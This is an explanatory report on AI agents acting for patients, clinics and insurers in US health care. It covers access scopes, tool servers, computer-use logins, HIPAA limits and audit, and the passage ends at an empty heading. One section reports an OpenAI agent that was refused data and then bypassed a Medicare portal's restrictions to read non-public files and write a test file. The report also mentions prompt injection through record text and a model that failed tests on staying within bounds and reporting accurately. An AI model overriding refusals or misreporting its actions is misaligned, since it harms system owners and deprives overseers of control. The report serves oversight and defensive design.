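# AI agents acting for patients and health systems: authority, audit trails, human review and accountability

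## What healthcare agents do and what changes when they act

An AI agent is software built on a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, that plans a series of steps and carries them out in other systems to reach a goal. In health care, agents read medical records, fill in insurers' forms and book appointments, and in a few places they renew prescriptions. Every agent has a principal, the person or organisation it acts for, such as a patient, hospital or insurer. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use, and it is often a different company from the developer that built it.

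Hospitals have long used software that does less than an agent. A prediction score, such as an estimate of a patient's risk of sepsis, only gives the doctor information. A chatbot only returns text to the person who typed the question. Fixed-rule automation can act, for example by texting every patient two days before an appointment, but a programmer specified each step in advance and the system cannot handle cases outside its rules. An agent starts from a goal and works out the steps from what it finds along the way. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scale AI agents* similarly defines agentic AI as AI that determines the steps towards a defined goal and also executes them. Problems can arise when an agent executes a step, because doing so changes something in a system that other people rely on.

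### Records, payers and the work between them

American hospitals and clinics keep patients' charts, orders and messages in an electronic health record (EHR). The payer, the insurer or public programme that covers a patient's care, keeps its own records in its own software. The payer requires prior authorization for many tests and treatments, which means the clinic must get approval before providing them. Prior authorization is part of utilization management, the payer's wider review of whether care is medically necessary and covered.

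Much of the work between clinics and insurers is copying information from one system to another. When a doctor recommends an MRI scan, the patient's record may already contain everything the insurer needs, but an employee still has to find it and re-enter it in a separate portal (OpenAI, *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams*, 2026). A computer-use agent does this as the employee would, by reading the screen, clicking, typing and moving between applications. *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT for Healthcare* (Pennic, 2026) describes this method as a workaround for cases where APIs, the interfaces that let programs exchange data directly, are inadequate.

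Any agent that handles American patients' records for a clinic works under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal law that restricts the disclosure of health information without the patient's permission. The law has exceptions for ordinary business, so a clinic doesn't have to ask the patient each time it sends a payer the details needed to approve and pay for a scan. Before handling a hospital's records, a vendor must sign a contract called a business associate agreement, and OpenAI requires that agreement for HIPAA-compliant work in its healthcare workspace.

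### Drafts and commit actions

A commit action is a step that takes effect outside the agent, such as signing an order, submitting a form or sending a message. Until someone or something takes that step, the agent's work is a draft, even if the wording is final. Pennic describes an OpenAI test in which the model read the notes on a child's fracture and a log of the child's weight. It then wrote a message to the caregiver with ibuprofen dosing instructions and cast care advice, along with a note for the chart. The message stayed unsent and the note unsigned, pending a clinician's approval.

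Children's doses of ibuprofen depend on weight, so a model that misread the log would produce a wrong dose. Once the message is sent, a parent may give that dose the same evening. Independent reviewers rated 99 percent of the model's actions clinically safe across 325 tasks, but in tasks like this one they were rating drafts, which a clinician still has time to correct.

### One MRI request from message to appointment

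OpenAI built its November 2026 demonstration around a patient's message that leads to an MRI authorization request. The example below follows the same path with an invented patient and adds two steps to bring her to the scanner.

A woman writes to her doctor through the clinic's patient portal. She twisted her right knee in the spring, and it still locks and swells. The clinic's agent opens the message, reads her chart, and finds the note from her first visit, an X-ray that showed no fracture, and a record of eight weeks of physiotherapy. It drafts a reply to her and an order for an MRI of the right knee. Her doctor reads both, makes any needed corrections, signs the order and sends the reply.

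The agent then opens the payer's portal and fills in the authorization form with the diagnosis, the symptoms and the treatment the patient has already tried. An employee checks the form and submits it, or the agent submits it if the clinic has set it up that way. The payer compares the form with its coverage criteria and approves the scan, refuses it, or requests more information. Once the approval arrives, the clinic's staff, the clinic's agent or the patient's own agent could book the scan.

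| Step | Who acts | Principal | Draft or commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the message about the knee | Patient | Patient | Commit |
| Read the message and chart | Clinic's agent | Clinic | Neither: the record stays as it was |
| Write the order and the reply | Clinic's agent | Clinic | Draft |
| Sign the order, send the reply | Doctor | Clinic | Commit (two actions) |
| Fill in the payer's form | Clinic's agent | Clinic | Draft |
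| Submit the form | Employee or clinic's agent | Clinic | Commit |
| Approve, refuse or request more | Payer's staff or software | Payer | Commit |
| Book the scan | Clinic's staff, clinic's agent or patient's agent | Clinic or patient | Commit |

Although all of this work is for the patient, the clinic is the principal of the agent that does most of it. This usually makes little difference, since the patient and the clinic both want the scan. It can matter during booking, when the clinic wants to fill its empty slots and the patient wants a time that suits her job. An agent of her own would follow only her instructions. *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nabile Safdar, the chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare, expects such agents to arrive and thinks health systems can either block them or build their own.

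### What changes when software takes the step itself

An agent's errors can take effect before anyone reads them. Suppose the agent writes "left knee" instead of "right knee". If it drafts an order for the doctor, the doctor may notice. If it submits a form without review, the first person to see the mistake may be the payer's reviewer, who finds no record of trouble with the left knee and refuses the scan. Omissions are worse because they are harder to notice. A participant in a Stanford-led interview study, *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), gave the example of a medication entry without its milligram amount, which is immediately dangerous.

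The second change is that an agent can repeat one mistake many times. If it misunderstands a field on a payer's form, it can spoil every request the clinic sends until somebody notices, whereas a clerk with the same misunderstanding would spoil only their own forms. Agents already handle large volumes of low-risk work. Becker's Hospital Review reports that an agent at Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Salt Lake City, sorted more than 150,000 internal IT incidents in five months. A fault in 1% of those cases would affect more than 1,500 incidents. That would be a nuisance in IT, but the chief executive of a healthcare AI startup told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues that he feared worse in medicine. He said that if software wrote patients' histories straight into permanent records with no one checking, a large enough number of patients would guarantee terrible mistakes.

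Some errors are harder to find because they do not repeat. A professor of medicine in the same study had asked a system of several agents which clinical trials a patient could join, and it sometimes found four and sometimes none. An investigator who reruns such a case may get the right answer and conclude that nothing went wrong. Linking agents together can also make errors more common. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents that rarely invented facts when working alone did so at rates approaching 14 percent when joined into a pipeline, because early mistakes left gaps for later agents to fill.

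An agent's actions also cross from one organisation into another. The clinic can easily correct "left knee" in its own chart, but the payer still has the wrong form, and if the payer approved it, the imaging centre has scheduled a scan of the wrong knee. Each organisation has its own software and staff, and none can edit the others' records. A doctoral student in the interview study said that even a wheelchair order passes between nurses, doctors and administrators, with forms to hand over at every stage. An executive in the study concluded that hospitals should keep vendors' agents close to the data and task they were built for. Computer-use agents, however, are designed to move between different organisations' screens.

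Finally, it becomes hard to say who decided. Imagine that the form in the MRI case leaves out the eight weeks of physiotherapy and the payer refuses the scan for lack of earlier treatment. The agent selected the facts, the doctor signed a correct order, the employee submitted a form that looked complete, and the payer's reviewer judged what was on it, but nobody decided to leave out the physiotherapy. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that in such cases developers describe their product as a mere tool, deployers point to the vendor's promises, and clinicians carry the liability whether or not they followed the software. Their evidence comes from interviews, and they did not trace responsibility through any actual case of harm, so their argument is better read as a forecast of how a dispute would go.

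### How much the systems called agentic did alone

The same study provides the most direct evidence on how much freedom these systems had at the end of 2025. It draws on interviews of 45 to 60 minutes each with 20 people in the United States, held between August and December of that year. They included people who develop healthcare AI, people who install it in hospitals, and clinicians who use it.

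The participants could not agree on what "agentic" meant. Developers associated it with planning, memory and tool use. Clinicians and the people who install the systems meant something narrower, closer to automating a workflow with concrete steps. One startup founder placed systems on a spectrum, from tools that only listen and take notes to conversational agents. A fellow in AI ethics would not use the word for most current products, because most do one task well but cannot chain several together. The professor of medicine thought it was a buzzword, because people promised that agents would do in 2025 what language models could not do in 2024, and then that "agentic systems" would do in 2026 what agents still could not.

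They agreed far more about autonomy. Nearly every participant said that current systems need continuing human oversight, especially in diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions. One researcher described the systems she knew as "0% autonomous". A typical example was an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, implanted devices that treat disorders such as Parkinson's disease. It cut the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, but the clinician still reviewed every change before it took effect. The participants attributed this reliance on human review to liability and regulation as much as to the technology. They saw agents succeed mainly in documentation, billing, scheduling and prior authorization, and one explained that startups favour such work because mistakes in it do little harm. That understates the harm in prior authorization, since the woman with the locked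 knee has to wait for her scan while a faulty request goes back and forth.

The study is a preprint, and its participants recruited other participants. About two thirds of them were researchers, students or fellows, and none of the listed roles was at a payer. They were better placed to know about clinical systems in academic hospitals than about systems used in call centres.

Reports from hospital executives suggest that the study is right about clinical agents but less so about administrative ones. Mass General Brigham told Becker's Hospital Review in early 2026 that it had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents, and an executive at Northwestern Medicine said that high-stakes clinical use was still in "the first inning". In administration, agents in Intermountain's call centre cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments, all of which are commit actions, and its human resources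 agent has resolved about 35,000 employees' questions without anyone opening a case. The executives did not say how often a person checks this work, but "near-total oversight" is probably too strong a description of administrative AI, though a fair one of clinical AI in 2025.

### The launches of autumn 2026

Throughout 2026, vendors promised that these systems would do more. OpenAI began the year with ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s growing healthcare footprint* lists alongside a suite of tools for hospitals. In the spring, a Google Cloud director announced an "agentic moment" for healthcare, in which AI acts across systems instead of only responding as chatbots had, according to TechTarget's *AI ROI, agentic innovation in spotlight as HIMSS approaches*. The autumn products are more deeply integrated into hospitals' and payers' own software.

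On 3 September OpenAI announced tools that let healthcare organisations connect ChatGPT to authorized patient records (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*). The computer-use agents followed on 16 November. They run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna models, and organisations can use them through OpenAI's programming interface or ChatGPT for Healthcare. Individual clinicians can use them through ChatGPT for Clinicians, which Pennic notes is free for eligible clinicians in the United States. On the same day, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* introduced more than 20 new plugins that connect ChatGPT to services from other companies, such as Availity, Redox and UpToDate.

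OpenAI's partners for the agents include CVS Health and Cigna Healthcare, which run health insurance businesses, and Abridge and Ambience, which make documentation software for clinicians. The work covers authorization requests, referrals, discharge planning and contact with patients between visits. One developer's models could therefore fill in the MRI form at the clinic and help process it at the insurer. Landi (2026), in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents*, describes the arrangement as a test on specific workflows.

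Google's Gemini for healthcare is in preview. It gathers information from health records, billing platforms, official guidelines and data from Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programmes, then suggests next steps and generates multi-step workflows. Its first customers include the hospital companies HCA Healthcare and Northwell Health and the insurers Highmark Health and Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, according to Engadget's *Google turns Gemini towards medical paperwork*.

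All these companies say that people stay in charge, but they differ in what they leave to staff and how precisely they describe it. AdventHealth, a hospital group that uses ChatGPT for Healthcare on the hospital's side of utilization management, has the clearest division of labour. Its physician advisors have the software summarise charts and draft a first rationale, and OpenAI describes the clinician as responsible for the final judgment. Google promises that humans will oversee workflows "where appropriate" and that "consequential decisions remain in qualified hands", which leaves open which decisions count as consequential. Signing the MRI order surely counts, but it is less clear whether choosing the facts for the payer's form does, even though that choice can determine whether the patient gets her scan.

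Cigna gave a similar assurance in September, when it announced a separate partnership with OpenAI on care for people with complex conditions, starting with cancer. It said that AI-generated information is subject to human oversight and that clinicians remain responsible for care. But TechTarget's *Cigna, OpenAI partner on AI-driven personalized cancer care* gives the example of a system that could automatically contact a breast cancer patient to ask about nausea after treatment begins. Sending that message is a commit action, and the clinician responsible for the patient's care may not have read it.

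OpenAI lets organisations that deploy its computer-use agents configure approvals, set what an agent can access, and record audit logs. A clinic can require an employee to check and submit every MRI form, or let the agent submit them all. The people interviewed in 2025 described human oversight as a condition of working in medicine at all, but these products let the deployer decide part of it.

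## How an agent gets access and how its authority is limited

An agent can get access to a clinic's systems through an interface built for software, which exchanges records as structured data, or by signing in to the same screens that employees use. The software interface lets the clinic grant specific, limited permissions, while a login usually lets the agent do everything the account's owner can do.

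### Connecting through an interface

American EHRs generally offer an interface based on FHIR, the standard format and method for exchanging health records. FHIR divides a record into typed pieces called resources, such as lab results and scan orders. HL7, the organisation that publishes FHIR, also publishes SMART on FHIR, a set of rules for giving outside applications access to an EHR. These rules build on OAuth, a general internet standard for giving one program limited access to an account in another without sharing the owner's password.

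An administrator first registers the software of the clinic's MRI agent in the EHR as a known client, with an identifier and the permissions it may request. Study Corner's *SMART on FHIR and OAuth2 Scopes*, a lesson for students, describes the remaining steps, which take place when someone uses the agent. The software looks up the address of the EHR's authorization server and sends the doctor there to sign in. The server then issues a temporary code, which the software exchanges for an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to every later request. With the token, the software also receives the identity of the patient whose chart the doctor has open. The EHR checks the token before it returns or changes any data.

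Each token carries one or more scopes, which are machine-readable permissions that define which data an application may read or write. In *Scopes and Launch Context*, part of the first version of the SMART rules, the scope `patient/*.read` lets an application read anything about the current patient. The scope `user/*.*` lets it read and write everything the signed-in user can reach, which for a hospital doctor may mean thousands of charts. Later versions allow narrower scopes, such as one that covers a patient's vital signs but no other observations. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which adapts FHIR for the United States, requires servers to support these narrower scopes for a single patient's data.

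A clinic's agent can have narrow permissions (scopes) if its developer requests them, but many developers don't. HL7's *SMART App Launch* describes broad access for applications as consistent with common practice, and adds that the user's privileges also limit what an application can reach. An agent that works through a doctor's sign-in can do only what the scopes and the doctor's account both allow. If the scopes cover all of a patient's notes but the doctor can't open those from the psychiatric ward, the agent can't open them either.

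Some agents work when no user is present, for instance to prepare authorization requests overnight for the next day's orders. For these, HL7's *SMART App Launch* has a separate arrangement called backend services, in which the agent's software proves its own identity and an administrator assigns its permissions in advance. Because there is no doctor's account to act as a second check and narrow the access, an overly broad scope takes full effect.

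OpenAI's connection to Epic, the largest supplier of EHRs to American hospitals, is an example of the interface route. According to the help page for OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare*, an administrator must set up the hospital's FHIR address and OAuth client, and each user then signs in with their own Epic account. Existing permissions for patients' charts still apply. Access is also read-only, as Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources* confirms. An agent using this connection could gather the facts for the MRI form, but it couldn't place the order in the chart. To let an agent place orders, a hospital needs a different interface with permission to write, or an agent that uses the screen.

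### Tool servers

An agent that works with several systems needs a way to find out what it can do in each. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI developer Anthropic released in 2024, is a common standard for this. A company or hospital runs a tool server, a program that gives the agent a list of functions and describes what each does and what inputs it takes. The agent picks a function and fills in the inputs, and the server carries out the request. Pennic's list of the plugins that OpenAI added in November includes at least one such server, from the medical terminology company IMO Health.

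A tool server lets the deployer limit an agent by leaving functions out. The clinic could offer one function that finds a patient's imaging reports and another that saves an unsigned order, but none that signs orders. The agent then can't sign an order through the server, whatever it concludes from the chart. The clinic can also build checks into a function, so that the one for saving orders accepts only orders for knee scans.

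These limits depend on how the clinic builds the server. The tool server needs its own access to the EHR. If a programmer gives it a token that covers every patient, only the server's code keeps one user's agent away from another doctor's patients. MCP's 2025 specification includes an authorization method based on OAuth but makes it optional. A server can label a function as read-only, but the label is only a hint, and under the specification, software should not rely on it unless the server is trusted. A hospital that wants a read-only function has to check what the function does or connect it with a token that does not permit writing.

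### Working through the screen

When a payer's portal or an older hospital system has no suitable interface, the deployer can give a computer-use agent a desktop and a login. The software running the agent sends the model a screenshot, and the model returns an action, such as a click or text to type. The software performs the action and sends a new screenshot, and this repeats until the task is complete.

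Computer use saves a great deal of integration work. Pearl Health, which works with independent medical practices, was drawn to it because those practices have EHRs from different vendors, and connecting to each is complex. The company also describes computer use as giving AI "full access" to the tools on a desktop. This approach is both convenient and risky because an agent can use the EHR or portal without being identified as an agent.

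Suppose the clinic signs its agent in as the employee who normally handles authorizations. Her account can search every patient in the clinic, change insurance details, message patients and cancel appointments, because her job includes all of those tasks. The agent needs only one chart and one form, but it gets all of her permissions, and the EHR has no separate rules for it. Employers can give staff such wide access because training, the risk of dismissal and the time it takes to open a chart limit how they use it. The risk of dismissal doesn't deter an agent, and an agent can open charts without stopping.

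Giving the agent its own account avoids much of this. The clinic creates a user called something like "imaging authorization agent" and gives it a role that can only open charts with a pending imaging order and prepare forms. The account keeps the agent's log entries separate from the employee's, and an administrator can disable it without locking her out. A separate account also fits better with HIPAA's security rule, which requires a unique identifier for each user of a system that holds electronic patient records.

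Giving an agent its own account has practical limits. Most EHR roles are designed for human jobs, so even the closest match may give the agent more access than it needs. The payer controls accounts in its own portal and may issue them only to named people, forbid automated use in its terms, or send a security code to an employee's phone at each sign-in. A clinic could easily end up with an agent that has well-restricted access in the EHR but uses an employee's login in the payer's portal.

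The deployer can also restrict the computer the agent uses. It can provide a virtual desktop with only the EHR and the payer's portal, block other web addresses, and turn off downloads. This keeps the agent from copying records to an unrelated website. But the account's permissions still determine which charts the agent can open in the EHR.

### What a deployer can limit

It is simplest to restrict an agent to certain patients through a programming interface, because a patient-level scope covers one person's record and the server rejects requests for anyone else's. An agent that works through the screen can search for and open any chart that its account can access. The clinic can narrow the account's role, but it will rarely create a new role for each patient. A scope can also separate lab results from notes, while a screen may show a patient's address, medications and psychiatric history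 next to the X-ray report that the agent needs.

Permission to write needs more care than permission to read, and a general permission to write doesn't distinguish saving a draft from taking an action that has effect. An agent that can create orders may be able to create live ones. The clinic has to enforce the distinction another way, such as by giving the agent an EHR role without signing rights or a tool that saves every order as unsigned. A payer's portal may offer no way to do this, because anyone who can fill in its form can also submit it.

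A cap on volume limits how many requests a repeated mistake can affect. If the clinic lets the agent submit 25 forms a day and an employee checks a few each evening, a misread field can spoil 25 requests before anyone has a chance to notice. A cap on value would hold back requests for treatment above a certain price. That makes sense for expensive drugs, but it would do little to catch the wrong knee in the MRI request, since scanning either knee costs the same.

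Access can also expire. An access token usually lasts for minutes or hours, but an application may hold a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. HL7 distinguishes "online" refresh tokens, which work while the user remains signed in, from "offline" ones, which keep working afterward. The MRI agent may need offline access if the payer takes days to reply, so the clinic has to set an end date for that access. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, argues that an agent's access to patient data should never be permanent and should be tied to a task. Okta profits from that advice, but it is sound, and it is much easier to follow with tokens than with a portal account that stays open until someone closes it.

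Finally, the clinic can require a person's approval, but the software has to detect when approval is needed. When an agent uses a programming interface, a request to submit a form has its own name, and the server can hold every request with that name. When an agent works on the screen, submitting the form is just another click, and the software has to infer from the screen image that this click has consequences outside the clinic. If the payer redesigns its portal and renames the button, the clinic should test the approval rule again.

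### Permissions for the MRI request

The table below uses invented numbers to show how the clinic might apply these limits in the case of the woman with the locked knee. If a patient used her own agent, she or a proxy would consent to its access.

| Action | Patients and data | Agent's authority | Cap or expiry | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message | Messages to this doctor's clinic inbox | Read | While the doctor is signed in | Scope and the doctor's privileges |
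| Read the chart | This patient: notes, imaging reports and physiotherapy records | Read | Last 12 months of records | Patient-level scope; date filter in the tool server |
| Write the order and reply | This patient: knee MRI only | Draft | One order for each message | Tool that saves only unsigned orders and unsent replies |
| Sign the order, send the reply | This patient | None: doctor only | Not applicable | Signing and sending rights in the EHR |
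| Fill in the payer's form | Facts that the form requests | Draft | Until someone submits or cancels the form | Agent's own portal account; instructions on which facts to use |
| Submit the form | The completed form | Commit after an employee approves | 25 forms a day | Pause and counter in the agent's software |
| Check for a decision | This request | Read | 30 days | Expiry date on the agent's access |
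| Book the scan | This patient: open slots at approved imaging centres | Commit after the patient accepts a time | One appointment | Scheduling tool that requires her confirmation |

Software can enforce most of this table, but the form is harder. The portal can require a diagnosis and reject a missing date, but it can't check whether the agent chose the right facts from the chart or included some that the payer didn't need. Those choices depend on the agent's judgment and on the employee who approves the form. Reading the chart raises a similar problem, because "notes" includes every note from the past year, even those unrelated to her knee.

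### HIPAA's minimum necessary standard

Under HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, a clinic that uses, discloses or requests patient information must make reasonable efforts to limit it to what the purpose requires. The standard also applies to vendors that work under a business associate agreement. It has several exceptions, including one for disclosures to another healthcare provider for treatment. The clinic can therefore send a surgeon the whole chart if he needs it to treat a patient's knee. A prior authorization request concerns payment, so the treatment exception doesn't cover it, and the clinic should send the payer only what the decision requires.

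Under the rule, the clinic must identify which people or groups on its staff need access to patient information, and which categories they need. For routine disclosures, it can write a standard procedure that sets in advance how much information to disclose. It must review each non-routine disclosure individually against set criteria. The clinic may not use or disclose an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify doing so.

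These requirements suit a clerk with a known task. Her supervisor can list the facts the payer wants for a knee MRI and show her where to find them. An agent starts with the goal of getting the scan approved and decides for itself what to look up. It may search for "knee", find nothing about physiotherapy, and open a general letter from another hospital in case it mentions physiotherapy. That letter may also describe a miscarriage or treatment for alcohol dependence. The agent has to open the letter to find out whether it is relevant, and in doing so it reads the sensitive part too.

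People face the same difficulty when they search a disorganised chart, but reading takes them longer, so they tend to stop when they have enough. An agent can read hundreds of pages in a few minutes, and its developer may find that it misses less when it reads everything. The clinic then has to weigh privacy against accuracy. If it restricts the agent to orthopaedic notes, the agent may miss the eight weeks of physiotherapy and the payer may refuse the scan, but if it opens the whole chart, it will have trouble explaining why a knee MRI required the patient's psychiatric history.

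Scopes help only partly, because they describe types of data, while the HIPAA standard depends on why the data is needed. A scope can include clinical notes and exclude billing records, but it cannot select only what is relevant to a particular request. The clinic can come closer to the standard by splitting the work. The agent starts with the order, the imaging reports and the notes from the clinic that ordered the scan, and it must state a reason before opening another category. A separate step then lets only the fields on the payer's form leave the clinic. This still relies on the agent to give honest and sensible reasons, but a compliance officer can inspect the procedure, and records the agent reads unnecessarily are not disclosed to the payer.

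European and British data protection law has a similar principle, data minimisation, which limits personal data to what is necessary for its purpose. Unlike HIPAA's rule, the principle has no general exception for treatment. A British or European hospital would have to justify the data the agent reads even if the agent were only preparing the chart for a surgeon.

### Enforced limits and written instructions

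A deployer can block an action with software or instruct the agent not to take it. An access token without write permission enforces a limit, because the server rejects any attempt to change the record. An instruction such as "Do not change the record" only makes an attempt less likely. Vendors may describe both as controls, so a hospital has to ask what would happen if the agent attempted a prohibited action.

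In Becker's Hospital Review's *Why hospitals are betting on ChatGPT for Healthcare*, AdventHealth's chief AI officer, Robert Purinton, said that the product restricted certain applications and connectors and did not connect to the live internet. He concluded that healthcare data could not leak outside. Blocking the live internet closes one important path for leaks, but his conclusion holds only while the settings stay the same. A hospital that later adds a connector or a computer-use agent needs to examine them again.

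The same product also has an improved memory feature that the business associate agreement doesn't cover. OpenAI turns it off by default, but a hospital may turn it on. OpenAI then expects administrators to tell staff not to enter patients' information while using it, so the protection depends on every employee remembering that instruction rather than on an enforced setting.

Instructions to an agent are still useful because no set of permissions can specify good judgment about which facts belong on a form, but they shouldn't be the only barrier to an action that could seriously harm someone. ICT&health, a Dutch trade publication, reports that OpenAI postponed its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September after internal tests reportedly found that it fell short of safety standards for staying within set boundaries and reporting its actions accurately. The healthcare agents run on an earlier model,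 GPT-6 Astra, so the tests don't show how often those agents overstep. Text inside a record or web page can also redirect an agent, because the model may treat words it was only supposed to read as instructions.

### The Australian Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent exceeded its authority on the website of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was running the agent internally on a routine task, researching public spending on medicines, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent was not working for a patient, hospital or insurer.

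Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a web portal that gives researchers aggregated figures, such as totals. When the portal refused an OpenAI agent some information, the agent bypassed the restrictions and reached both public and non-public files, though no one had asked it to test the site's security. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent found a way around blocks that had been telling it "no".

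OpenAI told the Australian government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records or personal information, deleted data, or kept a way to regain access. The portal was a standalone service with no link to Medicare claims, payments or individual patients' data. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

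The accounts disagree about whether the agent retrieved login credentials. ICT&health reports that it did, but OpenAI told the government in a notice, reproduced by Information Age, that it had found no evidence of the agent accessing credentials. The notice is more direct evidence of what OpenAI told Australia, though it comes from the company whose agent caused the breach. The government opened its own forensic investigation with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency.

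Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing past agent activity. On 10 September it emailed the agency responsible for Medicare, using an inbox for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after that. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach and why OpenAI had taken so long to report it.

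Researchers found signs of less serious behaviour at other health sites. Transluce, a non-profit AI research laboratory in San Francisco, found indications that an automated program had accepted the data-use terms of a public statistics service run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) while trying to submit a query. ICT&health reports that the query produced an error and that there was no data breach. Transluce could not reconstruct everything the program did. Accepting terms is a small commit action, but it can bind whoever the agent works for.

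The Australian case shows that an agent with an ordinary task can treat a refusal as an obstacle, and that a limit enforced by software is only as reliable as that software. The portal was an old system, and the minister responsible asked for its data to move to the government's better-protected site. The agent couldn't reach patients' records because the portal had no connection to them, whereas a clinic's MRI agent has a valid login to the system that holds the charts. The case can't be used to estimate how often a hospital's own agents will exceed their permissions, because the Australian agent had no account, no employer in health care and fewer safeguards than a commercial product.

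## Agents that act for patients

A patient's agent comes from outside the hospital or insurer, which has to decide whether to deal with it. Unlike a clinic's agent, which gets its account from the clinic, it has only the access that the patient can pass on. By November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all offered health AI to American consumers, and CVS Health was introducing its own. Most of these products read and explain records, and the ones that take actions do so mainly inside their owners' clinics and pharmacies.

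### Reading records and acting on them

OpenAI gave ChatGPT Health to a small group of early users in January 2026 and began opening it to users across the United States on 23 July, when it published *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Once a user connects medical records and Apple Health data, ChatGPT can compare a new test result with earlier ones or summarise what has changed since the last appointment, according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*. Healthcare Dive reports that ChatGPT can also help people compare insurance plans. ChatGPT can't add to or change a provider's records, according to OpenAI's November release notes, as reported by the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad in *ChatGPT Health يصل إلى أندرويد والكمبيوتر*.

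OpenAI's "dots", announced on 29 September, come closer to acting for patients. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes them as always-on personal agents, each with its own cloud computer and browser. A dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, keeps working after the user closes the chat, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. When combined with Health, it can remind a subscriber about preventive care that appears to be due, based on their records. A dot could presumably use its browser to sign in to a patient portal and book that care, but the health examples in the November notes include only reminders and suggestions.

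Microsoft's Copilot Health, announced in March, also reads and explains health data. It draws on records from more than 50,000 American providers and data from 50 types of wearable device, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI market heats up*. Anthropic launched health tools for consumers and organisations in January, but the functions Becker's lists, such as prior authorization and sorting patients' messages, are for organisations.

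Amazon's Health AI books appointments and manages prescription renewals. Amazon released it to members of One Medical, the primary care company it owns, in January and to any American customer in March. When a question needs clinical judgment, the tool passes the patient to a clinician by message, video or visit. CVS's Health100, which runs on Google Cloud's AI, is meant to schedule checkups, fill prescriptions and check what insurance covers. Axios' *CVS wants to become the AI front door to health care* reports that CVS planned to test Health100 with a small group before a wider release.

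Amazon and CVS can offer these actions because they control the systems that receive their agents' requests. When Amazon's agent books a One Medical visit, it writes to Amazon's own calendar, so nobody has to ask whose agent it is. An independent agent seeking the same slot needs another company's software or receptionist to accept its request.

Disputing a bill or appealing a denial is harder still, because the agent has to argue a case in the patient's name. The launch descriptions of these products mostly cover records, visits and medicines, but a general agent with a browser could still find an insurer's appeal form, fill it in and submit it once the user approves. The insurer would then treat the agent's wording as the patient's own statement.

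### How a hospital can tell whom an agent speaks for

A hospital needs to know that the person behind the agent is the patient, and that she authorised this software to do this task. Identity proofing establishes who the person is. A service such as CLEAR, ID.me or the government's Login.gov checks an identity document, matches it to its owner, and issues a login that other organisations accept. The usual American benchmark is Identity Assurance Level 2, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has asked the industry what makes it hard to get patients and caregivers to sign up for such credentials. WEDI, an industry group for electronic health data, has reproduced the questions.

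Many consumer agents rely on the patient's portal account. In ChatGPT, the user searches for a provider, signs in with that provider and gives consent, according to OpenAI. The company b.well Connected Health supplies the connection, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health to connect data from health apps, medical records*. The hospital normally checks the patient's identity when it opens the account, and the OAuth scopes show which data the patient let the application read.

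These safeguards disappear if the patient gives her portal password to an agent with a browser, just as they do when an agent borrows an employee's login. An agent that phones the clinic and recites her name and date of birth proves even less than one that logs in with her password.

HIPAA gives patients a right to see and copy their records, and a hospital generally has 30 days to comply. A patient can also sign a request directing the hospital to send an electronic copy to a named recipient, such as an app company. The hospital must verify who is asking, but it can't do so in a way that unreasonably delays access. The right covers only access to records, so it doesn't oblige a hospital to accept a booking from an AI agent or an insurer to negotiate with one. Medicare's form for appointing a representative in an appeal requires the representative's signature, which software can't give. An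 agent can still prepare the appeal for the patient to sign.

Many patients can't direct an agent themselves. HIPAA lets a "personal representative", someone with legal authority to make health decisions for a patient, exercise the patient's rights over the relevant records. Software can't be a personal representative, but a representative can use software. The hospital then has to check both that the representative has authority to act for the patient and that the agent is acting for the representative.

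| Patient | Who may direct the agent | What the hospital can check | Where it gets difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult who can decide | The patient | Portal sign-in or a proofed identity | The agent may be using her password |
| Young child | Usually a parent | Proxy account linked to the child's chart | A court order may limit one parent's rights |
| Teenager | A parent for most care; the teenager for care that state law lets minors accept alone | Proxy account with a restricted view | Pharmacy or insurance data may show a parent what the portal hides |
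| Adult who has lost capacity | A guardian, or the holder of a healthcare power of attorney | Court order or signed document | The document may cover only some decisions, and capacity may return |
| Adult who wants a relative's help | The patient, or the relative with her permission | Proxy access that the patient granted | Relatives often share a password instead |

OpenAI intends its connected health feature for the user's own records. A daughter managing her father's dementia care would therefore be outside the intended use if she connected his records, although families like hers may have the most work to hand over. Parents can switch Health off in a teenager's linked account, which disconnects the sources and deletes the synced data.

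### Whether a hospital may block a patient's agent

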